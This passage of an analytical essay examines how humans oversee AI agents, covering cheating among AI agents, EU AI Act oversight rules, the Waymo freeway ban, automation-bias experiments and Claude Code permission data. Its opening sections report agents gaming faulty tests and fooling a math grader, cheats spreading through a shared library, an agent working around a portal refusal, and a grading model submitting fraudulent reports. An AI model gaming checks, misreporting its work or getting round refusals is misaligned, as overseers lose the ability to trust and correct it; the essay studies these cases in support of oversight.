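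This suggests that Catalini, Hui and Wu's model leaves out an important risk. In the model, a reviewer either catches a mistake or misses it, and a caught mistake does no further harm. In Vaid's teams, other agents could still copy a mistake after it was caught. This does not refute the correlation penalty, because code written to pass one faulty test may be unusually easy for a reviewer to recognise, whereas a subtle error in a contract could fool both systems.

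Some of the remedies are simple. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings came too late once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated anyway. Using a fresh agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 39% of fresh agents given only the earlier agent's notes and 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. This supports Lee's advice to use a new copy for each task, and it suggests that companies should not show the next copy rejected work.

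The results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so the ranking may depend on the task. His experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them he planted the first cheat himself. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often cheating would start in an ordinary company.

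A case described by tbreak suggests that it can start without anyone planting it, and that detecting it is of limited use without the authority to stop it. A group of AI agents working through a set of math problems had solved 37 legitimately when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and they used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected. They audited the fake proofs, warned the others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but they could not block a submission. A company that uses one AI system to check another's payments has to decide whether the checker can stop a payment and, if it can't, which person will read its complaints.

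## Where human judgement is required, level by level

A company might want a person involved in a task because she catches mistakes, because she has the authority to decide what the AI system is for, or because somebody must answer for what it does. "Human in the loop" can refer to any of these roles, although they call for different people at different times. As AI becomes more reliable, there is less need for a person to catch mistakes, but the need for the other two roles hardly changes.

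### Catching errors, choosing goals and answering for results

A check pays for itself if

e × q × H > c,

where e is the share of results that are wrong, q is the share of wrong results that the person catches, H is the harm each one does and c is the cost of a check. In the earlier example of $1 reports, where each missed error did $1,000 of harm, the $30 check is worth its price as long as more than 3% of reports are wrong, or 6% if the expert catches only half the errors. The size of the harm matters as much as the error rate. If a single mistake could cost $10 million, the perfect $30 check would be worth making even if only one result in 300,000 were wrong. Better AI should therefore remove the need for routine checks long before it removes the need for rare checks on dangerous decisions.

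Authority is different, because someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can count errors. Suppose an invoice agent pays every supplier on the due date. Thousands of those payments are mistakes if the company's owner wants to pay small suppliers early, but none are if she wants to hold on to the cash for as long as possible. A better agent might guess her preference from old emails, but the guess would be right only because it matched what she wanted.

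A person or company must also answer for the agent's mistakes. If the agent pays a fraudster, the real supplier will still expect its money, the auditor will ask for an explanation, and the dispute may go to court. The agent cannot answer for the mistake itself, because it has no money to pay and no licence to lose. A better agent will cause fewer such disputes, but a person or company will still have to answer for each one. This doesn't require anyone to check every payment, since a company can answer for 40,000 payments that no one saw. But whoever answers needs some power over the result, because a clerk who must sign for the agent's payments and cannot stop them is only there to take the blame.

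### The argument from a power station

If AI also becomes better at choosing goals, it is less obvious that authority should stay with people. Mathematicians argued about this in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. The mathematician Terence Tao published two guest posts about it on his blog.

In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) imagines that an AI system has designed a one-terawatt fusion power station, which would produce roughly a quarter of the electricity the world uses. The design relies on principles that no person had thought of, and robots are ready to build it. Sahai wants communities of people to understand why the design works before anyone approves it. He does not ask them to repeat the AI's work, and he would let AI prove mathematical guarantees of safety.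 But a proof applies to a mathematical model of the power station, and somebody has to judge how well the model fits the real station. They can't draw on experience with similar stations, because there are none.

An obvious reply is that AI could also judge the model and then decide whether to build. Sahai calls this "a serious position", but answers that enormous decisions would then rest on reasons that no human community understands, and that human agency is "a value of fundamental importance". A fair objection is that he states this value without arguing for it. People who are content to let AI decide already accept that nobody would understand its reasons.

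Part of Sahai's argument still holds against the objection because it is about errors. If nobody has run a power station like this, nobody knows how often such designs fail, and people who understand the design may find a flaw in it. That is a good reason to involve them in the first station. The reason would be much weaker after AI had designed fifty stations that ran safely, and Sahai would then have to rely on the value alone.

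The other guest post, *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026), explicitly proposes a value as an axiom, that people should help humanity flourish, and accepts that not everyone agrees. Loh also observes that no intelligent species has ever given control of its own future to a much less capable one. He concludes that people must keep steering in every field, and that this will create more jobs than there are people to fill them, which will force AI to slow down.

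That conclusion depends mostly on the observation, because the axiom alone would support letting AI decide if its decisions helped people flourish more. The observation comes from animals that evolved to look after themselves, whereas developers train AI to be useful to people. Loh also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's one exception, a baby who controls its mother. The argument is about danger, so good evidence that AI was safe would weaken it. The prediction that AI will slow down also assumes that companies will wait for people to catch up, which competition may prevent.

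Loh responds to critics who think mathematicians should adapt and give up control. One of them, the economist Joshua Gans, sees the protests as incumbents losing control of their field. Doubts about Loh's motives don't affect his argument, though it is reasonable to be a little suspicious when a professor concludes that the world needs more mathematicians.

A better defence of Sahai's value is that people already accept it elsewhere. A patient can refuse an operation even if her surgeon is right that it would help, and a town can vote against a bridge that its engineers recommend. These rights do not depend on who decides better, so they would still hold if the surgeon never made a mistake. They are weaker when a decision endangers other people, so the owner of a power station has less freedom to reject expert advice than a patient, who mostly risks her own health. This defence will not persuade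 someone who also rejects these rights, but few people reject them.

In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) describe AI as a natural evolution of human tools and still insist that it must remain centred on people. So the belief that people should keep authority does not depend on AI being a new kind of technology.

### Five points at which people can decide

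People can exercise judgement at five levels of use. The first is release, when they decide whether to build a model and whether to let it out of the laboratory. The second is deployment, when they decide whether to use it for a particular job in a particular place, such as paying invoices in one office. Third, someone sets the agent's goals and permissions, including which accounts it may access. Fourth, a person may approve single actions while the agent works, such as any payment above $10,000. Fifth, someone accepts the result, for example by signing off the month's accounts.

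Aviation regulation has had layers like these for decades. According to Lawfare, the US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how airlines maintain it and where it may land.

The table lists what each view of AI requires. Supporters of the new-kind view have no shared programme, so the last column shows what their view implies.

| Level | Normal technology view | New-kind view |
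|---|---|---|
| Release | Testing and disclosure, with defences spread through society | Limits on release and, for some, a ban on building superintelligence |
| Deployment | Each field's regulator sets terms | The same, with new tests when the model changes |
| Goals and permissions | Narrow permissions | Narrow permissions that hold even if the agent tries to get round them |
| Single actions | Monitoring and automatic cut-offs, with approval only for risky actions | Monitors that are independent of the agent and can stop it |
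| Acceptance of the result | Review in proportion to the risk, and somebody who answers | The same, with evidence that does not come only from the agent |

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model of automation with a ten-step scale for how much the person or the computer decides. At step 1 the person does everything. At step 4 the computer suggests one option, and at step 5 it carries out that option if she approves. At step 6 she has a limited time to veto it, at step 7 the computer acts and then tells her, and at step 10 it acts without involving her. The model applies the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An invoice agent could be at step 10 for reading invoices and at step 5 for paying them. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose each step mainly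 by its effects on the person, such as her workload, her awareness of the situation, and whether she becomes complacent or loses her skills.

A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without her approval (step 5 or below). She is "on the loop" if it acts by itself while she watches and can intervene (roughly steps 6 and 7). Both phrases describe control over single actions, not who chose the goal or who can withdraw the system. A clerk might approve every payment without having any say in whether her company should use an agent, and a machine at step 10 might be tightly limited in where it can operate.

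AGI Friday's *Levels of Autonomy* extends the scale for self-driving cars to writing and programming. At level 2 the driver supervises and must notice for herself when to take over, while at level 3 she can read a book until the car alerts her. A company might prefer level 3 for its invoices because it frees the clerk's time, but this arrangement works only if the agent can detect when it needs help. In the Princeton tests, agents had not become consistently better at this.

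### Whether to build or release a model

The two views disagree most about release. Narayanan and Kapoor gave their side in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson accepts their account of AI's effect on jobs but thinks AI's unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary government action. For Narayanan and Kapoor, an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal policymaking process.

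They argue that attempts to restrict dangerous capabilities delay their spread by only a few months. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet non-proliferation has still taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government determined to stop the spread would have to license new models and restrict downloadable ones, and might eventually have to control researchers' movements. They add that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat all these controls.

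Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could help schools, hospitals and power grids test their own defences with AI, pay people who report security flaws, and screen synthetic biology orders. Their best precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has been "superhuman" at this for years and is free to download, yet it helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. They admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites.

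Both sides can cite events since May. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Public bodies clearly needed better defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor had warned. But defences help little if they come after the attacks, and the two concede that the American government has been slow to invest in defences.

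The opposite approach is to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objects that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists, which shows how hard it is to legally define something nobody has built.

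LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for a similar law in Britain. It supports AI that people can use as a tool, but argues that developers do not know how to control systems smarter than themselves. It therefore calls on Parliament to ban the pursuit of such systems, and suggests that the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, could enforce the ban.

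By Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests, such a ban is less extraordinary than it sounds. Congress would pass it in the normal way, and if the feared harm is a system escaping its developer's control, the developer is directly responsible, unlike a company whose customer misuses its product. The ban would still restrict companies before any harm had occurred, but its supporters would reply that nobody could repair this harm afterwards.

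Resilience seems the better answer to misuse, provided governments invest in it. It offers much less protection against a system that nobody can stop, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse. Their point that rivals catch up within months is still a serious problem for any ban in one country. The LabourList article therefore supports an international prohibition, which would be much harder to achieve than an act of Congress. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. The two views are closer on this ban, since Narayanan also wants people to remain involved in that process.

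*Radical Optionality* takes a middle position, in which governments now build the capacity to intervene and decide later whether to use it. Supporters of both views already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact belongs mostly at this level. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails". First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve science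 and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

Both views support openness and independent checks. The guardrail about stepping in is a goal that developers may not know how to meet. The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, but that phrase does not specify which decisions need a person. According to the same report, President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so the compact may not bind the country with the leading laboratories.

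### Where a system may work and what it may touch

There is much more agreement about deployment. In their joint Asterisk essay, both camps oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems. The European Union's AI Act also regulates many systems by their use. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure among the "high-risk" uses. The same language model could therefore count as high-risk when it ranks job applicants but probably not when it pays a company's invoices.

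This approach suits the normal technology view, because an employer or a bank can judge the risks of a particular job better than a developer can judge every possible use. Supporters of the new-kind view can accept it too, but they have more reason to want fresh approval when a supplier replaces the model, because behaviour that comes from training may change with the model.

Both views also support narrow permissions, and Microsoft has drafted rules for how its models should behave within them. THE Journal, which covers technology in education, reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If OpenAI's agent had followed such a rule, it would have stopped when the Medicare portal refused its request.

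Microsoft has not yet used the draft code in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, the code will state what Microsoft wants from its models, but training may not produce it. A company that uses such a model therefore still needs an account limit that the agent cannot raise. The limit also protects the owner's authority, because she has not really decided how far an agent may go if it can widen its own permissions whenever that helps it finish a task.

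### Stop buttons and second signatures

The AI Act's main provision on human oversight is Article 14, which deals largely with single actions and the acceptance of results (the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text). Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own information should have led them to reject it.

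For most systems, this puts a person on the loop rather than in it, because Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In policing, migration and border control, legislators can drop this requirement by law if they consider it disproportionate.

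Article 14 is mainly about catching errors, since its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But it also protects human authority, because the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, and the text does not require the system to be wrong. A recruiter could ignore an accurate ranking of applicants because she thinks her company should not choose people that way.

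Enforcement will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but would need much longer to find out whether anyone would press it in time. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has devoted a guide to this article, the *Human oversight guideline*.

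These requirements are not yet binding. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. The treatment of existing systems could matter more than the delay. The Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system on the market before the rules for it apply generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The effect of this provision will depend largely on whether replacing a system's underlying model counts as a significant change.

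When AI submits finished work, all three reasons for human judgement can apply to a person's decision to accept it. She may find a mistake, she decides whether the work is good enough for its purpose, and she answers for it afterwards. Approving Sahai's power station would be such a decision, as would approving any large project that people review between proposal and execution. Tao thinks the amount of automation people can profitably use is roughly proportional to how strictly they verify the work, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. By this standard, a company could let an agent do all of its currency conversions, which a second program can check exactly, but much less of its negotiation with suppliers.

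Under both views, someone must answer for the result, but the views differ on what evidence that person should accept. A supporter of the normal technology view might be satisfied with good records and a review proportionate to the risk. But OpenAI's grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings, which is a reason to want some evidence that the agent could not have written, such as the bank's own statement in the case of the invoices.

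### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis in which nobody approves a lane change or sits ready to take the wheel. Its cars are at level 4 on the driving scale, so when one can't handle a situation, it stops safely and alerts people who can help. For single actions, the cars are close to the top of Parasuraman and his colleagues' scale. People still decide where the cars may drive, and in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes that decision. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permit to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo began to use California's freeways the same month.

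In the spring of 2026, several Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in freeway construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct their software, and resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because it judged them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

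Waymo's safety record is nonetheless very good. The company says its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The 82% figure is based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to *Fortune*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times found from federal data that the cars' crash rate per mile is falling, although accidents involving them in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

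These figures make a weak case for putting a person behind every wheel to catch errors. Each one would cost a driver's wage and, if they took over often, might cause more accidents on ordinary streets than they prevented. But the figures don't show that the DMV was wrong, because a fleet with a good average can still have a serious fault. Suppose human drivers face the same risk on every mile, and a fleet has 83% fewer injury crashes than they do on 999 miles out of 1,000 but ten times as many on the last mile, which runs through construction zones. Its overall injury crash rate would still be 82% lower than theirs. Road workers would have good reason to object, especially since every car running the same software would have the same fault.

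People still had to catch Waymo's errors, but they could do so by looking for patterns across the fleet instead of watching each manoeuvre. A few officials with incident reports can do that for thousands of cars, which preserves most of the leverage. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April also let the DMV restrict only part of a company's service, and let the police cite the company when its cars break traffic laws. The cars therefore kept running on city streets, with Waymo accountable for them in place of a driver.

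How safe self-driving cars must be is a question of authority that can't be settled by measuring crash rates. Robert Sumwalt, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News in 2025 that they should meet a higher standard than human drivers. Someone else could reasonably accept any car safer than the average driver, because that would save lives sooner. Better software would make either standard easier to meet, but Californians and their officials would still have to choose between them.

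Human control was weakest during the emergency itself. Officers had to use their patrol cars to hold the taxi back. The DMV acted five days later, which is quick for a regulator but far too slow to stop a car at freeway speed. If the police had a reliable way to stop a driverless car, people could control single actions in an emergency without having to watch the rest of the journey.

Supporters of the normal technology view can cite the ban as an example of their approach working, since an ordinary agency used an ordinary permit to act before anyone was hurt. But the DMV could safely learn from incidents because each one was local and visible, and it could take the cars off the freeway afterwards. Nobody could recall a downloadable model that turned out to help people make a biological weapon. Success with deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether governments can safely wait for incidents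 before they restrict a release.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents came after an earlier round of corrections, so a promise of new software will not be enough. Waymo is still testing on freeways, with a trained specialist behind the wheel of each car.

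## How well people supervise AI in practice

A specialist behind the wheel of a Waymo test car is useful only if she notices when the car is about to make a mistake and can still drive well enough to correct it. Both become harder as the car improves, because she has less to do. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

### Bainbridge's ironies

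An engineer who regards people as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate, and must now also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people worse at both watching and taking over.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice that the operator no longer gets. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while someone out of practice makes it swing above and below the target. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but in an emergency there is no time to do so. Emergencies also require more skill than an ordinary day, because something unusual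 has probably gone wrong.

Even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A common remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

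Bainbridge's final irony is that the automated systems that least often need human intervention may need the most spending on operator training. In 1983 this was easy to overlook, because the people who watched automated plants had once run them by hand. She worried about the next generation of operators, much as Catalini, Hui and Wu now worry about junior staff.

### How researchers measure automation bias

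*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a clerk pays an invoice that an AI agent approved, although she knows the supplier has changed banks. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine did not prompt it, as when the clerk misses a duplicate invoice that the agent did not flag.

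These mistakes are hard to count in ordinary work, because wrong advice may be rare and often nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore use cases with known answers and make some of the advice wrong on purpose. The harm they measure depends on whether they compare wrong advice with right advice or with no advice. Suppose clerks judge 75% of invoices correctly by themselves, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 30 points lower than with right advice, but only 15 points lower than with no advice. Overall, these clerks do better with the advice than without it as long as it is right more than half the time.

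The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

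Those figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they overstate the harm relative to having no AI. They also come from a system that was wrong on 30% of the later cases, and few hospitals would keep such a system. But in a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and those are the cases where a company most needs an independent opinion.

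### Deciding together, before chatbots

Most research on people and AI making decisions together used older systems that classified images or predicted outcomes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

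The average hides a large difference between tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
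| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person had the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If they are right, then as AI overtakes people at more tasks, more work will resemble the hotel reviews, and letting a person overrule the AI will lower average accuracy.

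A reviewer who prevents one disaster may be well worth having, even if she makes a hundred other decisions slightly worse. She would have counted as a failure in these experiments, because they measured average accuracy. About 85% of the results came from choices among fixed options. When people and AI created something together, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

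In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why people combine advice badly by paying 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. (This is a different team from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who built the economic models.) The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the combined opinion of five senior radiologists.

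The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but its predictions did not improve their average performance, whereas the clinical history did. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found two errors behind this. People gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which is called automation neglect and is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 4 to 1. If the radiologist and the AI have both noticed only that shadow, the odds are still 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If she counts the shadow twice, she gets 16 to 1, or 94%. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting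 alone would still leave people better off with AI than without it, so the double counting must explain why predictions sometimes did harm.

They conclude that, unless people can learn to correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. That is probably good advice for a system whose mistakes people rarely catch, but it would be harder to follow where the law requires a person to make the decision.

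One group of radiologists trusted AI too little, and another made obvious mistakes by following it. These findings are compatible, because a person can give AI too little weight on average and still believe it in the wrong cases. Telling staff to trust AI less, or more, would then improve some decisions and worsen others, so staff need to know which cases to doubt.

### Doctors with wrong advice from ChatGPT

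Trials with language models have found similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

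Doctors who received only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the second group's three sound recommendations did no harm, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

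*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, treats a larger gap in scores as stronger automation bias. But some of the gap must come from losing good advice, and no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The trial also did not include untrained doctors. Training may have helped a little, but it did not make these doctors safe reviewers.

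Doctors also ignore good advice from language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial, in which information arrived step by step, found a modest improvement.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some reassuring evidence from real clinics. In a randomised trial, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is consistent with doctors reviewing the chatbot's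 report carefully, but also with doctors never reading it. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the doctors would have caught one.

### Recruiters who knew the AI discriminated

Recruiters are supposed to catch unfairness as well as mistakes. In 2023 researchers at the European Commission tested whether they do, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had help from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and some from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

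Participants followed the fair and unfair AI equally often, so their oversight failed to correct the unfair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because people overrode it in favour of applicants from their own country.

This may have been a deliberate choice rather than inattention. Participants earned more if the people they chose performed well, and in the researchers' checks the generic hiring model was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair one. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. Someone who follows a discriminatory AI for that reason has already noticed the problem, so paying more attention would not change her decision, although clearer instructions from her employer might.

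People find bias harder to notice when nobody tells them about it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants with help from a simulated AI. HR Dive reports that people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias. With a severely biased one, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations, and *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

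A better AI can make people worse at reviewing its work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier recruiting experiment on "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but, with higher-quality AI, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. The explanation is that people make less effort when they expect the AI to be right. In the economic model of Agrawal and colleagues, this is a rational response to a better tool. It becomes a problem when the company relies on the same person to catch the tool's remaining mistakes.

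### Programmers who approve almost everything

Programmers supervise AI agents more often than anyone else, so their habits suggest what may happen in other offices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for permission before it ran commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests on most plans with an automated check that blocks risky actions. One reason, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), was that users approved 97% of permission requests.

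That figure alone does not show that anyone was careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random without reading them also approves 97%, but would stop only about one of the dangerous requests on average.

To tell these reviewers apart, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that would not have surprised Bainbridge. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

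| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the company had used both the testers and the check, the testers would have caught only six commands beyond the 937 that the check stopped. They caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that a person and a machine can also miss the same things.

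When a reviewer catches so few errors, a check is worth paying for only if errors are much more common. In the earlier example of $1 reports, a perfect $30 check paid for itself if more than 3% of the reports were wrong. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors is worth $30 only if more than 22% of the reports are wrong, and an AI system with that error rate is too unreliable to use.

Programmers at work may supervise AI better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product that lets customers use its agents for longer without interruption. But its data on real use show that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built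 Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

When Claude showed users a plan before starting work, they rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and can compare it with what they want, whereas they may be asked to approve a command for the fiftieth time that morning without understanding what it does. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not to the user's taste, so the figure does not show that people catch 39% of dangerous plans. It does suggest that they pay attention when reviewing plans.

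### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people's habits change with experience, before the company changed the default. New users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the point where Claude stops.)

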